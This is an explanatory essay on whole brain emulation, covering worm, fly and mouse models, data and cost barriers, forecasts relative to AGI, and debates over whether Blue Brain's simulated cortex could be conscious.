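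niconiconi's later updates make the case less clear. Dalrymple said that $1 million in seed money would have kept the project going, so the worm may have been neglected as much as it was difficult. A 2014 post by Kaufman gives the technical obstacle. Nobody could read the strengths of a living worm's connections or say how learning changes them, so every simulation was of a generic worm that could not learn. Kaufman proposed a better test: train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scan both, and see whether the simulated worms differ in the same way. Blue Brain's composite models could not attempt anything like this.

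Zanichelli and colleagues describe later progress with BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that reproduces the worm's zigzag movement in a simulated body. They also describe an experiment by Randi and colleagues, who stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses, and even a perfect scan of the wiring would have missed this signalling.

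Small animals aren't always the easiest to measure, either. Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely.

### Fruit flies, mice and the value of a scan

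The fruit fly gives better evidence about the method that Blue Brain did not try. Researchers have traced the wiring of a whole adult fly brain, and in 2024 Shiu and colleagues used it to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe how the model works. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The number of synapses in the scan sets each connection's relative strength, and the predicted transmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, adjusting it until sugar-sensing neurons drove a feeding neuron at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

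The model's predictions about feeding and grooming matched 91 percent of 164 experimental results. Some of these results came from real flies in which the researchers had switched particular neurons on or off. Blue Brain had far more realistic neurons but no traced wiring, and it never predicted an animal's actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because feeding in a fly depends on a fairly fixed circuit that biologists already knew well, while experience constantly changes a rat's cortex. But it suggests that accurate wiring can matter more than detailed cells, at least for some behaviour.

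The model is also far from an emulated fly. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it leaves out the direct electrical connections between cells. It can't learn, fly or sing. Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system from partial wiring maps. They trained the unknown parameters on motion detection, and the trained network reproduced known properties of real cells. Training may fill in what a scan leaves out, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the values that a particular fly had.

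No one has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up about 0.2 percent of the brain. Schons says models of the mouse brain still cover only regions of it, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

Zanichelli and colleagues also provide a scale that runs from pure simulation to full emulation. Blue Brain's compartment models reach the top of the scale for neurons. Its wiring is one step below the top, which requires a verified connectome. The project never attempted that step, so its failure to produce a human brain provides little evidence about how hard the step is.

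### Data as the main barrier

A lack of computing power cannot explain why there is no convincing emulation of a worm. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call the shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than hardware. In Sandberg's 2014 model, by contrast, hardware was most often the last requirement to be met.

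The cost of mapping wiring has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Anatomists can take as long as they need over dead tissue, but activity has to be recorded in a living brain, and nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal fast enough to distinguish single spikes. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain, and sample them only about twice a second. The electron-microscope images used to map wiring also show little of the chemistry that makes one synapse stronger than another. Researchers would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, which they do not yet know how to do reliably.

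Blue Brain's experience with synaptic strengths counts against scan-based emulation. Its team had to estimate most of them, and a scan alone would have supplied the right connections but not their strengths.

The most useful data would combine neural activity and wiring from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, then scanned its brain. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million since 2019.

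### Dates and costs in 2026

Schons gives rough forecasts for three sizes of brain.

| Brain | Neurons | First convincing emulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About 140,000 in the fly | 3 to 8 years from 2026 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2030s | About $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

The estimates in the mouse and human rows assume success with the smaller brains, and Schons calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for a human.

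The case for optimism rests mostly on cheaper wiring maps. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the computer's tracing. Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut the checking about eightyfold, which would lower its cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons also expects savings from expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

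The cost forecast for a human emulation is harder to defend. Schons scales up from the mouse and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, which is more than the tens of billions forecast for the entire emulation. Costs would have to keep falling for the forecast to hold.

"Emulation" also has a looser meaning in these forecasts than in the roadmap. Schons expects the first models to combine data from many animals or people and to lack any individual's memories or personality. In this respect, the human model forecast for the 2040s would resemble Blue Brain's composite rat more than a copy of a particular person's brain, which would come later, if at all.

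### Whether AI comes first

The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) argues that human emulation is unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Its date for emulation comes from Schons, so it is not independent support for that date, but it adds an argument about what would remain slow even with very capable AI.

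The memo's main concern is learning. The equations for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are well established, but the rules by which synapses change over hours and days depend on proteins and gene activity that current models leave out. Nobody can follow a synapse in full detail over that time, because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisable but altered, like a person under the long-term influence of a drug.

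Advanced AI could speed up the analysis, but neurons grown for experiments still take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The memo allows three to twelve months for working out the rules, two to four for the mouse test and another two to four for the human scan. The memo therefore puts emulation at least about a year after AGI. These are rough estimates, made with help from the AI model Claude, and they assume enormous spending on equipment.

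Work on emulation might also speed up AI development. Nick Bostrom warned in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it could lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a brain and might be harder to make safe. The EA Forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further and argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that partial progress, which is much more likely, would mainly make AI more capable.

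Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two large examples of partial progress, so far offer little support for the warning. They mainly produced databases, models and software for neuroscientists. The Human Brain Project did develop computer chips inspired by neurons, but Frégnac thought in 2021 that conventional computers might well improve faster. The warning applies more directly to research that discovers how brains learn, and Blue Brain's best-known model did not include learning.

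## Whether a simulated piece of cortex could be conscious

Markram expected a finished Blue Brain to have a mind. In 2008 he told Lehrer that a brain built correctly would "do everything". Asked whether that included self-consciousness, he replied, "When I say everything, I mean everything." He regarded consciousness as a massive amount of information passing between brain cells, and saw no reason a precise model of that information could not be conscious.

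He also had a plan for observing what such a mind experienced. He expected a complete simulated rat brain within two years and wanted to install it in a robotic rat. His team would match the robot's sensations to the voltages in its simulated cells, then use those matches to turn voltages back into a film of the rat's experience. But the film could show only what information the simulated brain held about its surroundings. That wouldn't establish that the brain was conscious, because a security camera holds such information too and nobody thinks it has experiences.

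By 2010 Markram was more careful. In *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner 2010), an interview with *Discover* magazine, he described gamma oscillations, rhythms of 40 to 80 cycles a second, which arose in the simulated column without anyone programming them in. According to a well-known theory, these rhythms bind perceptions together and are the basis of consciousness. Markram still didn't think Blue Brain was conscious "at this point". He compared consciousness to the change from a liquid to a gas, and said it was hard to know how much detail a model would need before the change occurred.

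Markram made more modest claims in later interviews. In 2020 he told Mackenzie, in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, that his early promises were "vision statements", and listed ten scientific milestones, none of them about consciousness. Around the start of 2026 he said in The Innovator's *Henry Markram On Brain-Based AGI* that a digital brain "acts like a real brain", which is a claim about activity and behaviour. The idea that Blue Brain might become conscious came from Markram's general view of the mind, and no result of the project supports it.

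### The roadmap's criteria for a mind

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap puts consciousness near the top of its scale of success for emulations. It lists mind emulation, which produces experiences, and "personal identity emulation", in which the copy is a continuation of the original person, so that someone about to undergo the procedure would have a self-interested reason to care what happens to the copy. Sandberg and Bostrom include these criteria because they interest philosophers, but call them poorly understood and don't examine them.

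*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* states that mind emulation assumes multiple realizability, the philosophical idea that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Pain, for example, would have to be possible in silicon as well as in cells. Less ambitious goals don't need this assumption. An emulation that could do a particular person's job would meet one of the roadmap's other criteria whether or not it felt anything.

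The scale leaves out emulations of parts of a brain, so it does not apply to a block of cortex, even one copied from a real animal.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The usual case for conscious emulations rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes in turn, whatever the material. Its best-known supporting argument imagines a surgeon who gradually replaces a brain with electronics. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, credit the thought experiment to Pylyshyn, and the philosopher David Chalmers later developed it. In outline, it runs:

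1. A neuron affects the rest of the brain only through the signals it sends, which depend on the signals it receives and on its own internal state.
2. A chip could, in principle, send the same signals in every circumstance.
3. If a surgeon swaps one neuron for such a chip, the other neurons carry on as before, so the person speaks and acts as before.
4. The surgeon can repeat this until no neurons remain, and the person will still report seeing colours and feeling pain.
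5. It is implausible that experience would vanish at one swap, or that it would fade away while a clear-headed person went on insisting that nothing had changed.
6. The person with a brain of chips is therefore conscious.

Whether a chip could replace a neuron depends partly on scale separation, since the chip may have to track a great deal of chemistry to send the right signals. Markram's view of perception raises another problem. He told Kushner that the brain represents the world in the branches of its neurons, not in their spikes. If he is right, a chip that copied only the outgoing spikes might preserve the person's speech but not their perception.

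The claim that experience couldn't fade without the person noticing rests on intuition and hasn't been proven. Some patients with brain damage sincerely deny that they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. But the intuition still has some force, because those patients' brains are malfunctioning, whereas the person with the chips reasons as well as ever.

The argument also ends with a brain of chips, one for each neuron, wired together as the neurons were. Blue Brain's computers were not built that way. According to Kushner, each processor in the 2010 machine simulated about a thousand neurons. To extend the argument to an ordinary computer, a functionalist has to add that one processor can replace a thousand chips by calculating what each would have done.

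Even with that addition, the argument supports only the claim that a copy of a conscious original would be conscious. Blue Brain's 2015 model combines data from many rats, so it has no conscious original, and nobody knows whether a block of such cortex, kept alive on its own, would feel anything. If functionalism is right and the model is faithful, the model is as conscious as the living block would be, but the block might not be conscious at all.

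### What a living block would lack

The *Scientific American* article *Proust among the Machines* (Koch, 2019) describes global neuronal workspace theory, a prominent functionalist theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most brain activity stays local and unconscious. When activity in a region passes a threshold, it spreads through a network of long-range neurons that links the front of the brain with other distant areas. The information it carries can then be used for planning, memory and language, and this broadcast makes the information conscious.

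A block of cortex two millimetres tall has no distant areas to broadcast to. Blue Brain's 4.2-million-neuron model is much bigger, but it lies entirely within the part of cortex that handles touch. Workspace theory therefore gives no reason to think either model is conscious, although it implies that a faithful copy of a whole human brain would be.

Blue Brain's models have no body and lack senses, movement and learning. This makes them poor imitations of an animal, but it doesn't by itself rule out experience. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, point out that people remain conscious without many of the abilities we associate with a mind. Dreamers are almost cut off from their surroundings, and patients with locked-in syndrome can hardly move. A patient known as H.M. was plainly conscious even though he had lost the ability to form new long-term memories.

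Human consciousness seems to need a working cortex and thalamus, along with chemicals that modulate their activity. The 2015 model left out these chemicals and had only artificial fibres in place of a thalamus. Active firing is also not a good sign of consciousness, because consciousness fades early in deep sleep while, as Koch and Tononi note, neurons in the cortex and thalamus stay about as active as in quiet wakefulness.

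### Integrated information theory

Koch and the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi defend integrated information theory, of which Tononi is the main developer. The theory ties consciousness to how the parts of a physical system affect one another. On this theory, even a perfect simulation of a whole brain would not be conscious if it ran on an ordinary computer.

In their 2008 article, Koch and Tononi explain the idea with a digital camera. A sensor with a million pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But each pixel works independently, so cutting the sensor in half would not change how either half behaves. A person's view of a room can't be divided like that, because they see the colours together with the shapes and the left side together with the right. The theory's measure of integrated information, Φ (phi), is meant to be high for a brain and negligible for the sensor.

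To find Φ, one works out how the current state of a set of connected parts changes the probabilities of the set's past and future states, and then how much of this influence would be lost if the set were cut into pieces. If some cut would lose none of it, Φ is zero. Only the set with the highest Φ counts as a conscious entity, so two people in conversation do not form a third mind.

*Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) applies the theory to brain simulation. One row of a figure shows a human brain, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer, a Blue Brain model of a cortical column and a few transistors. According to the caption, even an accurate biophysical simulation of the human brain on a digital machine "would not be conscious like us". Blue Brain's column represents digital brain simulations in general, and the argument doesn't depend on any fault in the model.

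According to Tononi and Koch, a simulated brain lacks the causal powers of a real one, just as a simulated star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer's own causal powers belong to its transistors. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very low Φ. Koch adds that Φ is the same whether the computer is simulating a brain or calculating taxes.

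On this view, electronics could still be conscious if engineers built the brain's connections into the hardware itself, which Koch calls neuromorphic hardware. Koch could therefore accept that a brain made of suitably wired chips could be conscious and still reject the claim that one processor can replace a thousand of those chips. The theory also allows tiny amounts of experience in very simple circuits. If it is right, the living slices that supplied Blue Brain's data may have had a trace of experience that a perfect simulation of the same tissue would lack.

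Koch and Tononi had been more willing to accept behavioural evidence in 2008. They proposed asking a machine to describe what was happening in pictures, and would have considered it as conscious as a human if a judge couldn't tell its answers from a person's. Their doubts about brain simulation were practical, since even the roundworm's nervous system had no working model and a model of the human brain would have millions of parameters "whose values are only vaguely known". By 2015 they held that no behavioural test could be enough to establish consciousness. A network whose signals run only forwards can imitate one with feedback loops, at least for a limited number of steps, yet its Φ is zero. This objection would remain even if Blue Brain had measured every parameter correctly.

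### The functionalist reply

Koch argues that simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make it wet. Functionalists can answer that some things do survive simulation, since a simulated calculator gives real sums and a simulated chess player plays real chess. The dispute is over whether experience is more like wetness or arithmetic, so such analogies illustrate integrated information theory without supporting it.

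The theory's best evidence also fits functionalism. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's cortex and record the electrical response through the scalp. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or becomes uniform. Tononi and Koch report that a score based on this difference had separated conscious from unconscious states in everyone tested by 2015. But the score measures activity, which a faithful simulation would reproduce, so a complete simulated brain ought to get the same score as a waking person, whatever hardware ran it. Markram told Mackenzie that his team could already compute the electrical field of its simulated microcircuit, a step towards predicting scalp recordings.

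The conclusion about computers therefore depends on calculating Φ for transistors. *The Problem with Phi* (2015), a critique of the theory, notes that the mathematical details have changed with each version. Tononi and Koch wrote only that they "suspect" a computer would break up into small systems. Koch later stated much more confidently that a simulated person would feel nothing.

Functionalism has its own puzzle, and Gidon and colleagues demonstrate it with a simulated brain of five neurons. A green light makes all five fire, while a red or blue light makes only one fire. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light, then attached a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current whenever a neuron's voltage departs from the recording. Under red light, the clamp forced the network to respond as if the light were green. Under green light, the clamp injected no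 current, and the neurons drove one another exactly as before.

The clamp still removed the network's ability to respond differently to red. If the computation includes what a system would do with other inputs, the clamp changed the computation without changing the activity. A functionalist who thinks this computation produces an experience of green must then accept that a device that does nothing can alter the experience. Gidon and colleagues expect a similar result with more realistic cells, such as Blue Brain's model neurons.

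A functionalist can reply that attaching the clamp is a real physical change, just as locking a door changes a room even if nobody tries to leave. It still seems odd for a present experience to depend on whether the clamp would prevent activity that never occurs. Integrated information theory has the same consequence, because Φ also depends on states the system could have entered. Gidon and colleagues don't count this as a formal problem for integrated information theory, because the theory concerns what a system is, not what it does. That seems generous, since the result is as strange for integrated information theory as it is for functionalism.

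### Why Blue Brain's results cannot decide

Functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory can agree about every spike in a simulation. Koch, who supports the integrated information theory, grants that a sufficiently faithful copy of a dead person's brain would wake up, talk and recall the person's memories. Blue Brain's successful predictions about calcium or visual contrast therefore support its model of the tissue, but they don't favor either theory of consciousness.

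A finished emulation might not settle the matter either. Sandberg and Bostrom think enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. Such success would persuade people who already take behaviour as a guide to experience, but Koch expects a simulation to behave the same way while feeling nothing.

Markram told Lehrer that failing to create a conscious computer might be even more interesting than succeeding, because scientists would have to ask, "What are we missing?" But they would first have to know that they had failed, and they might not be able to tell from the robotic rat's behavior. If the rat bumped into walls, as Markram put it, there would be a problem, probably in the model's cells or wiring. If Koch is right, the rat could run every maze perfectly and still lack experience.

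Tononi and Koch suggest a more direct test, which is to connect a neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain and see whether the person's experience changes. A reported change would be informative, but if the circuit sent exactly the signals that the missing neurons would have sent, the person would give the same report whichever theory was true.

### Ethics under uncertainty

The question has practical consequences because Markram wanted to simulate disease. He told Kushner that simulation was the only way to study neurological disorders, and the project hoped to help explain depression and schizophrenia. A model of depression is more useful when it reproduces more of the illness, and a whole-brain model that reproduced enough of it might suffer. Markram told Mackenzie that simulation complements animal experiments rather than replacing them, so this suffering would not simply replace that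 of laboratory animals.

Sandberg's 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* argues for treating an emulated animal with the care due to the original. Blue Brain's existing models would require very little care by this standard, because their nearest living counterpart is a piece of tissue in a dish, where the welfare concern is mainly about the rat that supplied it. A convincing emulation of a whole mouse would require more care, especially as a laboratory could run the same painful experiment on it thousands of times.

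Gidon and colleagues worry more about the opposite mistake, that people will credit machines with feelings they don't have and protect those machines at the expense of human beings. Their clamp gives a reason to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but that doubt is weak grounds for ignoring possible pain in a detailed copy of a mouse's brain.

Some precautions would also be more burdensome than others. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), an essay collection whose introduction cites Blue Brain, raises the question of whether people may switch off an artificial mind. Koch expects conscious machines to bring demands for a right not to be deleted. Such a right could oblige a laboratory to keep every copy of a simulated mouse indefinitely. Blocking the mouse's simulated pain signals in experiments that don't need them would be a much smaller burden.
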